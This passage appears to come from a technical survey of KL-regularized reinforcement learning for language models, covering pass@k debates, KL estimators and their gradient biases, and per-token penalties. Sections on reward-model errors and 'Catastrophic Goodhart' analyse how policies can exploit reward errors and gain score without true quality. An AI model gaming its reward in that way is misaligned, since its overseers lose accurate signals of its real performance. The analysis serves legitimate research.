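These limits bear on a dispute about reasoning models. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with their RL-trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. On a 2024 competition exam, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

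Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new ones. They manually checked some of the reasoning behind rare correct answers and found most of it valid, so lucky guesses don't explain the base models' lead. Drawing 32 responses per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but greatly lowered pass@128.

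The fall in pass@k at large k is hard to attribute to the objective. With a 0/1 reward, the tilted posterior never gives correct answers less probability than the reference model does, on any prompt, so its pass@k can't be lower at any k. Suppose a base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but pass@128 falls from 96% to 51%. No tilted posterior could produce that fall in pass@128. But the guarantee doesn't extend to new problems, which most of the published comparisons use.

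Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned low perplexity to the trained model's responses, meaning that it gave their tokens high probability on average. They took this as evidence that the base model could already generate those responses. But they tested only two problems, and perplexity can be low even when the base model would almost never take a decisive step. A single token with a probability of one in a million raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only about 1.4%.

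*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also found that more questions lost a verified solution after RL than gained one, at the sampling budgets tested. According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a 2025 paper called ProRL objects that such experiments used narrow domains and stopped training too early. The survey concludes that RL mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the limits of the base model's ability.

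Another reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), claims in its full title that RL can go beyond the base model. A curriculum orders problems from easier to harder, which is one way to move the sampler in steps. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model, always picking its most probable next token, solved only after RL. The base model solved all 29 within 64 random attempts, and 23.5% on the first. The paper still found a modest gain in reasoning from longer training.

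Much of the disagreement is about the number of attempts. A language model gives every response some probability, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. If the base model solves a problem within 64 or 1,024 attempts, $e^K$ is small and RL should handle the problem well. The harder test is whether training in steps can reach solutions that the base model would need millions of attempts to find, and we can't determine that from a few hundred base model samples.

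### When missing the posterior is protection

If the fourth answer is wrong and its reward of 10 is a reward-model error, the posterior is correct 0.3% of the time, while the run that never sampled that answer is correct 65% of the time. In such cases, limited sampling protects the policy from the reward model's worst mistakes.

This protection is weaker for errors that work on many prompts. Suppose a phrase wrongly raises the reward model's score on every prompt and appears in one response in a million. With 16 draws for each of 10,000 prompts, training should sample it about once in six passes through the data, and the update could then make it more likely on other prompts too, because all prompts share the same parameters. A brilliant answer that works for only one prompt has to be found by sampling that prompt.

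*Catastrophic Goodhart* studies reward errors with heavy tails, meaning that no decaying exponential bounds the frequency of extreme errors. The earlier example of a useless response with a score of 1,000 showed how little KL is needed to exploit such errors. The paper's main theorem proves that with heavy tails, the KL needed for a given gain in reward can shrink toward zero. Suppose a reference response scores above u with probability 1/u³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds 1.5 to the average reward and requires 0.013 nats of KL. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million also adds 1.5 but requires only 0.00003 nats. If the extreme scores are errors, true quality hardly changes.

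This doesn't show that the KL-regularized optimum is one of these policies. With such a reward, Z is infinite at every β, so the tilted posterior doesn't exist and J has no maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes the low-KL policies as only one family of high scorers and says the outcome depends on the training dynamics. It also proves that lowering β raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper bound.

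Sampling is a much stronger barrier here than KL. Scores above a million turn up once in $10^{18}$ draws, although the policy that favours them is almost 0 nats away. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a separate version of the $e^K$ rule for rare events, in which K is the divergence of the target conditioned on the event. That divergence is 41 nats here, and $e^{41}$ is about $10^{18}$. The ordinary rule makes the search look easy because it uses the near-zero divergence of the whole policy. Training in steps could still reach these scores by starting from scores above 10, which turn up once in a thousand draws.

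The paper also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. The samples had at most 30,000 sequences, too few to show errors that occur once in a million draws. A direct search for high-scoring text found only sequences that the reference model would almost never write. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

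Its suggested safeguard is a light-tailed or bounded reward. A 0/1 checker is bounded, but it can still accept wrong answers. The tilted posterior multiplies the reference probabilities of correct answers and accepted wrong answers by the same factor, so accepted wrong answers become more likely than correct ones only on prompts where the reference model already produces them more often.

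## KL estimators and the gradients they produce

Training can miss good responses because it samples too few, but the KL penalty raises a separate problem that more samples don't solve. Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so a training program estimates the divergence from the responses it draws. It then needs the gradient of the divergence, which is the direction in which to change the network's parameters. Simply differentiating the estimate produces no penalty at all for some estimators, and the penalty of a different divergence for others. The effect is easiest to see when a whole response counts as a single choice, as in the three-answer prompt.

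### Three estimates of one divergence

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a short blog post, compared three estimators. For a response y drawn from the policy, they are

$$K_1=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},\qquad K_2=\tfrac12 K_1^2,\qquad K_3=K_1+\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\Big)$$

K1 is the log-ratio whose average is the KL divergence. K2 is never negative and usually varies less, but its average differs from the KL. K3 adds a correction term, $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$, to K1. The average of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ over the policy's responses is the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1, so the correction averages to zero and K3 is unbiased. The correction also tends to be high when K1 is low, so it cancels part of K1's noise.

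Suppose the policy on the three-answer prompt is the tilted posterior for β = 0.5, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16. Its true KL is 0.474 nats.

| Estimator | Value for the wrong answer | Value for either correct answer | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −0.82 | 1.18 | 0.474 | 0.95 |
| K2 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.568 | 0.17 |
| K3 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.474 | 0.015 |

A single sample scored with K3 gives nearly the exact answer. Schulman found the same ranking with two normal distributions whose KL was 0.5. The standard deviation was 2 times the true value for K1, 1.73 times for K2 and 1.7 times for K3. K2 had a bias of 25%, while K1 and K3 were unbiased. When the KL was only 0.005, K2's bias fell to 0.2%, and the standard deviation was 1.42 times the true value for K2 and K3, compared with 20 times for K1. For normal distributions with equal variance, K2's bias is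 half the square of the KL, so K2 would on average estimate a true KL of 10 nats as 60.

Schulman's conclusion that K3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator" holds only when the policy is close to the reference model. The posterior for β = 0.1 gives the wrong answer only once in about 5,500 draws. K3 is 0.81 for a correct answer and 4,397 for the wrong one, and the true KL of 1.61 is their probability-weighted average. Half of that average comes from the wrong answer, which a sample of 4,000 draws would miss 48% of the time. K3's standard deviation is 59, compared with 0.13 for K1.

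Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, saw this instability in a real model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. K1 gave a KL from the original model of 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while K3 gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. K3's high variance came from occasional negative reviews, which were common before fine-tuning and very rare after it. They attribute K3's low average to numerical instability, but a sample that misses the rarest responses would also lower it.

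Their analysis also shows that K3 has lower variance than K1 only when the variance of $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ (the chi-squared divergence) is less than twice the Jeffreys divergence (the sum of the KLs in both directions). The policy for β = 0.5 meets this condition (0.88 against 1.80), but the policy for β = 0.1 does not (3,524 against 16). *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) shows that between two normal distributions, K3's variance is infinite unless the policy's variance is more than half the reference's. It also shows that K3 is biased if the reference model can produce responses that the policy cannot. For example, with a policy uniform on [0, 1] and a reference uniform on [0, 2], the KL is 0.69 but K3 averages 0.19.

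### Why an unbiased value can have a biased gradient

Noise and bias in the value matter for a developer who logs the KL, but training uses only the gradient. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) showed that an estimator can have the right average value and still have the wrong average gradient. Their argument starts from the fact that changing the policy changes the average of an estimator k in two ways. It changes the number k(y) for each response, and it changes how often each response appears:

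$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

Automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed, so using the estimate as a loss gives only the first term on the right.

The vector ∇log π(y) is called the score, and it points in the direction that makes y more probable. Its average over responses sampled from the policy is zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0.

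K1 depends on the parameters only through log π, so its derivative is the score, which averages zero. Using K1 as a loss adds noise to training and no penalty. All of the true KL gradient lies in the term that automatic differentiation leaves out, so the correct gradient is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[K_1\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

K2 is half the square of K1, so its derivative is K1 times the score. On average, this is exactly the correct gradient because two errors cancel. K2's value is biased, and the program drops the term $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[K_2\,\nabla\log\pi]$, which is part of the gradient of K2's true average.

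K3's derivative is $(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ times the score. The 1 contributes nothing on average. In the other part, the policy's probability cancels against the denominator, which leaves an average over the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla K_3]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$$

This is the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction. Liu, Liu and colleagues describe the same result as an approximation. The score should be multiplied by $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, but K3 multiplies it by $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. The two factors agree only to first order, when the two probabilities are close. If a response is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, the correct factor is 4.6 and K3's is 0.99. If it is 100 times less probable, the correct factor is −4.6 and K3's is −99. K3's correction is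 therefore too weak on responses that are much more probable under the policy, and far too strong on the rare samples that are much less probable under it.

If each of the three answers has its own logit, the difference between K3's average gradient and the true gradient can be computed exactly. K3's average gradient for each logit is the policy's probability minus the reference's. At the posterior for β = 0.5, the two gradients are nearly equal. For the wrong answer, K3's is −0.45 and the true one is −0.46, and both are 0.34 for the common correct answer and 0.11 for the rare one. At the posterior for β = 0.1, the true gradient for the wrong answer is −0.0018 and K3's is −0.80, about 440 times as large.

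### The correction term is the whole penalty

The correction in K3 began as an optional device for reducing noise. Schulman considered adding any multiple c of it to K1:

$$K_c=K_1+c\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}-1\Big)$$

The estimate equals the true KL on average for every c. The c that reduces variance most depends on the two distributions and is hard to calculate, so Schulman chose c = 1, which guarantees the estimate is never negative.

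Tang and Munos point out that the average gradient of $K_c$ is c times the gradient of KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π). The log-ratio contributes nothing to this average, so the regularization comes entirely from the correction term. Setting c to 0 removes the penalty, and setting it to 2 doubles it. A negative c would push the policy away from the reference model, although the reported KL would still be right on average.

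Therefore, a developer who tunes c to reduce noise unintentionally changes the strength of the penalty. At the posterior for β = 0.1, the c that minimizes the variance is 0.0023. That value would make the KL estimate exact for every draw, but it would also make the penalty 440 times weaker than with c = 1.

### Where training with K3 ends up

When the loss combines the reward with a differentiated K3, the average update climbs a different objective, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$. Raising the probability of a response y slightly raises this objective at a rate of $r(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$. At the optimum the rate must be the same for all responses, since otherwise moving probability from one to another would help. If λ is the common rate, solving for the policy gives

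$$\pi_{K_3}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

The constant λ is larger than the highest reward and takes the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Tang and Munos suggest finding it with a binary search.

The formula comes from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020), where the reference is the move distribution that a neural network predicts and the rewards are estimates of each move's value. Grill and colleagues showed that AlphaZero, which plays board games by searching ahead, spreads its search over moves in a way that approximates the distribution the formula gives. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes that distribution as the policy that equalizes the search's score for every move, and solves for λ with Newton's method. Grill and colleagues found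 the regularization in a heuristic that already worked, whereas RLHF developers usually have the exponential tilt in mind.

For the three-answer prompt, λ must satisfy 0.8β/λ + 0.2β/(λ − 1) = 1, which reduces to a quadratic. At β = 0.5, λ is 1.153, so the wrong answer has probability 0.4/1.153 = 0.347. The two optima compare as follows.

| β | Wrong answers under the tilted posterior | Wrong answers under the K3 optimum | Effective temperature of the K3 optimum |
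|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.5% | 55.3% | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 35.1% | 34.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 6.8% | 18.8% | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 7.8% | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 0.8% | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.08% | 0.12 |

At β = 0.5 both policies are 65% accurate, so a test at that setting would not reveal a problem. As β shrinks, the posterior's share of wrong answers falls exponentially in 1/β, while the K3 optimum's share falls only in proportion to β. Cutting β from 0.1 to 0.001 lowers the K3 optimum's effective temperature only from 0.26 to 0.12. The opposite KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference model produces, so this optimum never suppresses a response as completely as the posterior does.

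With a 0/1 reward, K3 changes only the temperature, but with graded rewards it also changes the shape of the optimum. Suppose the common answer scores 1, the rare answer scores 2, and β is 0.5. The tilted posterior is 0.17, 0.24 and 0.59, and each extra point of reward adds 2 to the log-ratio. The K3 optimum is 0.20, 0.07 and 0.73. Here the first point of reward adds 0.68 to the log-ratio and the second adds 3.41, so no single temperature reproduces this optimum. The top score gets such a large boost because λ is only just above it.

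The change matters for GRPO, which uses K3 as a separate loss. The earlier resting points for GRPO assumed the exact KL gradient. Under that assumption, with very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation sent the policy to 100% accuracy at β = 0.5. With K3, the policy settles at 87% for β = 0.5 and at 96% for β = 0.25. The exact gradient fades as accuracy approaches 100%, but K3's average pull on the log-odds of success remains β times the gain in accuracy. In practice this pull is uneven, because near 100% accuracy most groups contain no wrong answer and the occasional wrong one carries a very large factor.

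Tang and Munos call it a bug to use K3 as a loss. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the KL and the choice of estimator as design decisions. Both positions are consistent with the mathematics, because the K3 objective is legitimate and has a unique optimum. A developer could reasonably prefer it because it keeps more of the reference model's behaviour. But under this objective β is not the temperature of an exponential tilt, and the reward–KL frontier does not predict where a run will end.

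### Tang and Munos's simulations

Tang and Munos checked the derivations on problems with 100 possible responses, where they could calculate the exact answer. They drew the reference model's logits from a normal distribution and repeated every experiment 100 times. By default, each update used four sampled responses and a learning rate of 1.

They first compared the gradients directly. With more samples, the error of the correct gradient kept shrinking, while the errors from differentiating K1 and K3 levelled off, because averaging removes noise but not bias. Next they started the policy far from the reference model and minimized the KL alone, without a reward. The correct gradient brought the policy closer to the reference, as expected. Differentiating K3 also brought it closer, because both directions of KL are zero only when the two distributions agree, but it did so more slowly. Differentiating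 K1 made the KL grow over time, because the updates were zero on average and the parameters drifted at random.

The main experiment used normally distributed rewards, started the policy at the reference model, and tracked KL(π‖$\pi^*$), the policy's distance from the tilted posterior. The reported values are divided by the starting distance, so 1 means no progress. Under the correct gradient, the distance fell and then levelled off, at a lower value when more samples were used. Differentiating K1 or K3 brought no such improvement, and for K3 the final distance stayed high even with larger samples. K3's distance from its own predicted optimum, β$\pi_{\text{ref}}$/(λ − r), fell more smoothly as the sample grew, so K3 training converges to that distribution instead of $\pi^*$.

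With the correct gradient, the policy's remaining distance from the optimum comes from noise, some of which is avoidable. At the posterior, subtracting β log Z as a baseline makes the update zero for every sample, as in PPO. If an update subtracts a baseline from the reward but not from the KL term, each sample contributes a leftover constant times the score. These contributions average to zero but still move the policy at every step. Tang and Munos found that a baseline for the KL term, the average log-ratio of the other responses in the batch, lowered the gradient's variance only marginally. But they measured the error of the KL gradient alone, so their test couldn't show how the noise in the reward and KL terms cancels near the posterior.

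The simulations have only 100 responses and adjust each one separately. They confirm which target each gradient leads to, but they don't show how large the difference is for a language model, where the policy often stays close to the reference and responses have many tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) and both gradient papers address that question.

### Getting the gradient right

The simplest fix is to use K2 as the loss. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which describes a training algorithm without a critic, adopts K2 for this reason after ruling out the other two estimators. It is equivalent to compute K1, treat it as a constant, and multiply it by log π before differentiating. PPO does this when it subtracts β·K1 from the reward.

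A more general repair restores the missing term. Let ρ be PPO's probability ratio, taken here over a whole response. On fresh samples ρ equals 1, so multiplying an estimate by it doesn't change the value. But the gradient of ρ is the score, so differentiating ρk gives

$$\nabla(\rho\,k)=\nabla k+k\,\nabla\log\pi$$

whose average is the full gradient of the average of k. The K3++ estimator in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) is K3 multiplied by this ratio. On every single sample, the terms in $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ cancel and leave K1 times the score, the same gradient that K2 gives. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reaches that gradient another way, with a loss that reports K3's value and passes K2's gradient to the optimizer. Both keep K3's steadier number for monitoring, but neither trains differently from K2 on fresh samples.

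When the ratio ρ is included, K1 and K3 produce the correct gradient because their values are unbiased, but K2 produces the gradient of its biased average. So K2 is the right choice only when the program differentiates it without the ratio.

When the algorithm makes several passes over one batch, the responses come from a slightly older policy and ρ is no longer 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that K2's gradient is then also biased, though generally less than K1's or K3's. Zhang and colleagues ask what weight each variant needs in this setting to recover the exact gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues say that implementations with a separate KL loss usually omit the weight, whereas PPO applies it automatically because its KL term is part of the advantage. The bias doesn't necessarily change the final target, because an update with a matching baseline is still zero for every sample at the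 posterior, whichever policy drew the response.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also discuss a penalty from MiniMax-01, a language model, for developers who mainly want stability. It replaces the log-ratio with the difference π − $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which lies between −1 and 1, so no single sample can cause a huge update. But its optimum isn't a tilted posterior, because the penalty is half the squared distance between the two distributions. The optimum adds (r − μ)/β to each reference probability wherever the result is positive, with μ chosen so that the total is 1. On the three-answer prompt at β = 2, both correct answers gain 0.17, which gives probabilities of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22. The ratio between the correct answers falls from 3 to about 1.5, so this penalty distorts the shape even with a 0/1 reward.

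### Reducing the noise without changing the target

Correct gradients can still be noisy. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise with Rao–Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a sampled quantity with its exact average wherever that average is computable. Nobody can average over all possible responses, but a language model writes one token at a time and computes the probability of every possible next token as it goes. The estimator therefore works in three steps:

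1. Draw a response from the policy as usual.
2. At each position, calculate the exact KL between the policy's and the reference model's distributions over the next token, given the tokens drawn so far.
3. Add up these values over the response.

K1 sums the log-ratios of the sampled tokens. The new estimator has the same expected value as K1, is never negative, and never has higher variance. The extra computation is of the same order as computing the next-token probabilities.

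Suppose the first token of the earlier misshapen policy, with probabilities of 0.35, 0.63 and 0.02, decides between wrong and correct, and the second decides between the two correct answers. The exact KL at the first token is 0.48 nats. After a correct first token, the KL at the second is 0.18, because the policy favours the common answer far more than the reference does. Adding the KLs gives an estimate of 0.66 when the first token is correct and 0.48 when it is wrong. The estimate averages 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 1.09 for K1 on the same policy.

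The gain was smaller on the film-review model, where the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, roughly halving the variance. Much of the noise comes from which text the model samples, and the method does not reduce that part. K3 with its correction scaled by the best multiple, estimated from 1,000 samples, did no better than K1.

The same idea gives a gradient estimator. One part of its gradient at each position changes the next-token distribution, and the other changes the chance of reaching that position. Amini and colleagues prove that the estimator's expected squared error is no larger than that of the K1 gradient. They trained the film-review model with RL five times with each estimator. Reward and KL varied widely across the K1 runs, while the runs with the new gradient consistently reached high rewards at moderate KL.

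They also trained 18 models with each estimator, using values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL, 76% came from the new estimator, and the share rose to 95% among models with a KL below 5. Both results were statistically significant. The experiment compared the trained models only with each other, so it doesn't show how close either group came to the optimal frontier. It also covered only one small model and one task. Both gradients are unbiased and target the same posterior, so the difference between the groups comes from noise that the finite runs didn't average out.

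## The penalty on whole sequences: in the reward or in the loss

The estimators in the previous section treated a whole response as one choice. But a language model makes a separate choice at every token, and an early token affects how far the model diverges from the reference model at later tokens. A training program therefore has to assign the penalty to individual tokens, either in the reward or in the loss.

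### Two placements

RLHF with PPO subtracts β times the log-ratio K1 from the reward, so the penalty is a fixed number when the loss is differentiated. GRPO instead adds a K3 estimate for each token to the loss and differentiates it along with the other terms.

The gradient of an estimator's expected value has two parts, the gradient of the estimate itself and the estimate times the score. Putting the penalty in the loss gives only the first part, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. K1 therefore works in the reward and adds only noise in the loss.

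K3 gives a wrong gradient in either place. In the loss it penalizes the opposite divergence, KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π). In the reward, for a response that is a single choice, it has the average gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$$

Near the reference model the two divergences almost cancel, so there is hardly any penalty. Further away, KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π) can outweigh the other divergence and turn the penalty into a bonus. At the three-answer prompt's posterior for β = 0.1, the bonus is 4.8 nats. The resulting objective has no maximum, because KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π) grows without limit as the policy's probability of giving any one of the reference model's responses, including a correct one, approaches zero.

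Using the same estimator in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of the KL gradient, so the gradient is correct for K1 and K3 when the samples come from the current policy.

### What a per-token loss leaves out

Let $\ell_t$ be the log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities for token t, given the tokens before it. The log-ratio of the whole response is the sum of these terms. Tang and Munos write the gradient of the sequence-level KL as

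$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{s\ge t}\ell_s\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t|y_{<t})\Big]$$

The weight on token t's score is the sum of the log-ratios from token t onward. Earlier log-ratios drop out because they are already fixed when the model chooses token t, and the score averages to zero over that choice. Later log-ratios stay because they depend on the choice of token t.

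A per-token loss replaces the inner sum with $\ell_t$ alone, even if it uses K2, which has the right gradient for a single choice. Tang and Munos call the result a partial gradient. It accounts for how each token's distribution differs from the reference model's, but not for each token's effect on the text that follows.

Suppose the first token on the three-answer prompt is either X or Y. X leads straight to the rare correct answer, while after Y a second token determines whether the answer is the wrong one or the common correct one. The reference model picks X 5% of the time, and after Y it is correct 16% of the time.

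With β = 0.5, training raises the chance of a correct answer after Y to 58%, which adds a KL divergence of 0.46 nats at the second token. Choosing Y is therefore worth 0.58 in reward minus 0.23 in later penalty, or 0.35. Under the per-token loss, Y counts for the full 0.58, so the policy chooses it too often. The table shows the policies that training with exact gradients would converge to.

| β | Gradient | Wrong | Common correct | Rare correct | Ratio of the correct answers |
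|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Whole sequence (tilted posterior) | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 0.5 | Per token | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 4.8 |
| 0.25 | Whole sequence (tilted posterior) | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 3 |
| 0.25 | Per token | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 12 |

As β goes to zero, the per-token ratio approaches 19 to 1, because both first tokens then lead to a near-certain reward and the first token's probabilities stay at the reference model's 95% and 5%. A per-token loss can thus distort the shape of the policy even with a 0/1 reward, exact gradients and a fully flexible model.

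The penalized reward J is only 0.006 lower at β = 0.5, but this example has just two tokens. In a 1,000-token solution, the weight on the first token is missing 999 of its 1,000 terms.

### K3 in the loss matches no sequence-level divergence

With K3 as a per-token loss, the average gradient is the sum over positions of the gradient of the next-token KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π), with the preceding text drawn from the policy. The gradient of KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π) over whole responses is the same sum, but with the preceding text drawn from the reference model. If the policy writes some opening in half of its responses and the reference model writes it in one of a thousand, the K3 loss gives everything after that opening 500 times the weight it has in the whole-response gradient.

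Tang and Munos conclude that this loss doesn't follow even a partial gradient of any existing sequence-level divergence. The three-answer prompt can be used to check this. A divergence between distributions over whole responses depends only on the responses' probabilities, so the optimum under such a penalty can't depend on how the text splits into tokens. With K3 in the loss at β = 0.5, the three answers' probabilities end at 0.35, 0.49 and 0.16 if the first token decides between wrong and correct, but at 0.32, 0.54 and 0.14 if the first token is X or Y, although the rewards and the reference model's probabilities are the same in both cases.

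Applying K3 to the whole response at once would avoid this inconsistency but is impractical. Suppose each token of a 1,000-token response is 2% less probable under the policy than under the reference model. K1 for the response is then about −20, while the ratio inside K3 is about 600 million.

*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order and so have no simple left-to-right token probabilities. The paper treats the whole response as one action and compares the three estimators on Sudoku puzzles. With K3 the reward stayed low, and with K1 it fluctuated and then fell to zero. With K2, training was stable and the reward was the highest of the three.

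### Four combinations on two language models

In *A Comedy of Estimators* (December 2025), Vedant Shah and colleagues tested K1 and K3, each in the reward and in the loss. They first used a toy model that generates binary sequences, where they could calculate the true gradient. Only K1 in the reward had low bias, and K3 in the reward had the highest.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition-style training problems in MATH, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They sampled five responses to each prompt and used the average reward of the other four as the baseline for each response, without dividing by the standard deviation.

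| Estimator and placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Result on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Exact sequence-level KL | Stable, highest accuracy of the four |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable for Llama except at β = 0.1, and for Qwen at some values |
| K3 in the reward | Exact KL minus a per-token opposite KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Per-token opposite KL | Stable, lower accuracy than K1 in the reward |

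When training with K1 in the loss was stable, it performed about as well as training without a penalty, as expected from the zero average gradient. Shah and colleagues suggest that the other runs were unstable because the zero-mean term added too much noise. They attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to high bias and variance, and the missing maximum described above is a more specific reason to expect trouble.

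The team compared the final accuracy of the two stable combinations on two mathematics tests and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward was more accurate than K3 in the loss. The average relative improvement was 6% in mathematics and 19% in the sciences on Qwen, and 16% in mathematics and 4% in the sciences on Llama.

Another experiment supports the idea that the gradient matters more than the estimator. The team trained Qwen for 150 steps at β = 0.1 with K1 in the reward, K1 in both the reward and the loss, and K3 in both. All three setups have the correct average gradient, and each beat K3 in the loss alone on every evaluation. K1 in the reward did best on mathematics, and K3 in both did best on the sciences.

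Higher accuracy doesn't show that a policy is closer to the tilted posterior. In these experiments accuracy fell as β rose, and on a separate code-reasoning task the run without any penalty did best. A method could therefore be more accurate because it applies a weaker penalty. Shah and colleagues found that K3 in the loss kept KL($\pi_{\text{ref}}$‖π) lower, while K1 in the reward lowered the policy's entropy, but they say these differences don't directly explain the gap in accuracy.

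### Comparing the gradients at equal KL

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the same MATH problems, with a reward for matching the reference answer, and plotted the training reward against the KL of whole responses. Differentiating K1 gave the least reward for a given KL, whatever the value of β. The correct gradient and differentiating K3 gave similar curves when both used β = 0.001.

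They suggest that the KL stayed low enough for the two directions of the divergence to be nearly equal, and that they might differ in long training runs. Another explanation is the 0/1 reward. With that reward, when a response is a single choice, K3 causes only an error in temperature, which doesn't show up in a plot of reward against KL, however large the KL.

A comparison at equal β can reveal this difference, which may be part of why *A Comedy of Estimators* found a gap and Tang and Munos didn't. On the three-answer prompt at β = 0.05, the K3 optimum still gives wrong answers 4% of the time, while the posterior almost never does. In real training runs, accuracy gaps also depend on generalization and on how far each run has converged, so this difference explains the direction of the gap but not its size.

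Tang and Munos saw large differences when the policy started far from the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL alone. The per-token K3 loss barely reduced the KL. The per-token loss with the correct single-choice gradient reduced it steadily, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it faster. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses sped up learning further, and so did dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens.

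### Samples from an older policy

On later passes over a batch, the responses come from an older version of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and a token's contribution needs the importance weight

$$w_t=\frac{\pi(y_t|y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|y_{<t})}$$

GRPO's KL term lacks this weight, and Zhang and colleagues add it by multiplying each token's K3 by $w_t$. They reported accuracy up to six percentage points above DAPO on competition mathematics. Their method also changed the clipping and periodically replaced the reference model, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weight.

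DeepSeek (2025) adopted the same correction for DeepSeek-V3.2. Because the program differentiates the weight too, the correction also restores the intended direction of the KL, as in the K3++ estimator, and multiplies each token's score by $w_t\,\ell_t$.

DeepSeek was mainly concerned about tokens that the current policy rarely produces but the reference model often does. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.1 when it was sampled, and now has 0.001 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model. The uncorrected K3 gradient multiplies the token's score by 1 − 500 = −499. The corrected one multiplies it by 0.01 × log(0.002), or −0.06, about 8,000 times smaller. According to DeepSeek, the large multipliers made updates noisy, and the noise accumulated until it degraded the samples and destabilized training.

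DeepSeek describes the corrected gradient as unbiased, but the formula is still a per-token loss. It leaves out each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens, so the gradient is unbiased at most for the KL at each position. DeepSeek also found that the best penalty strength varied by domain, and that in mathematics a weak penalty or none could work better.

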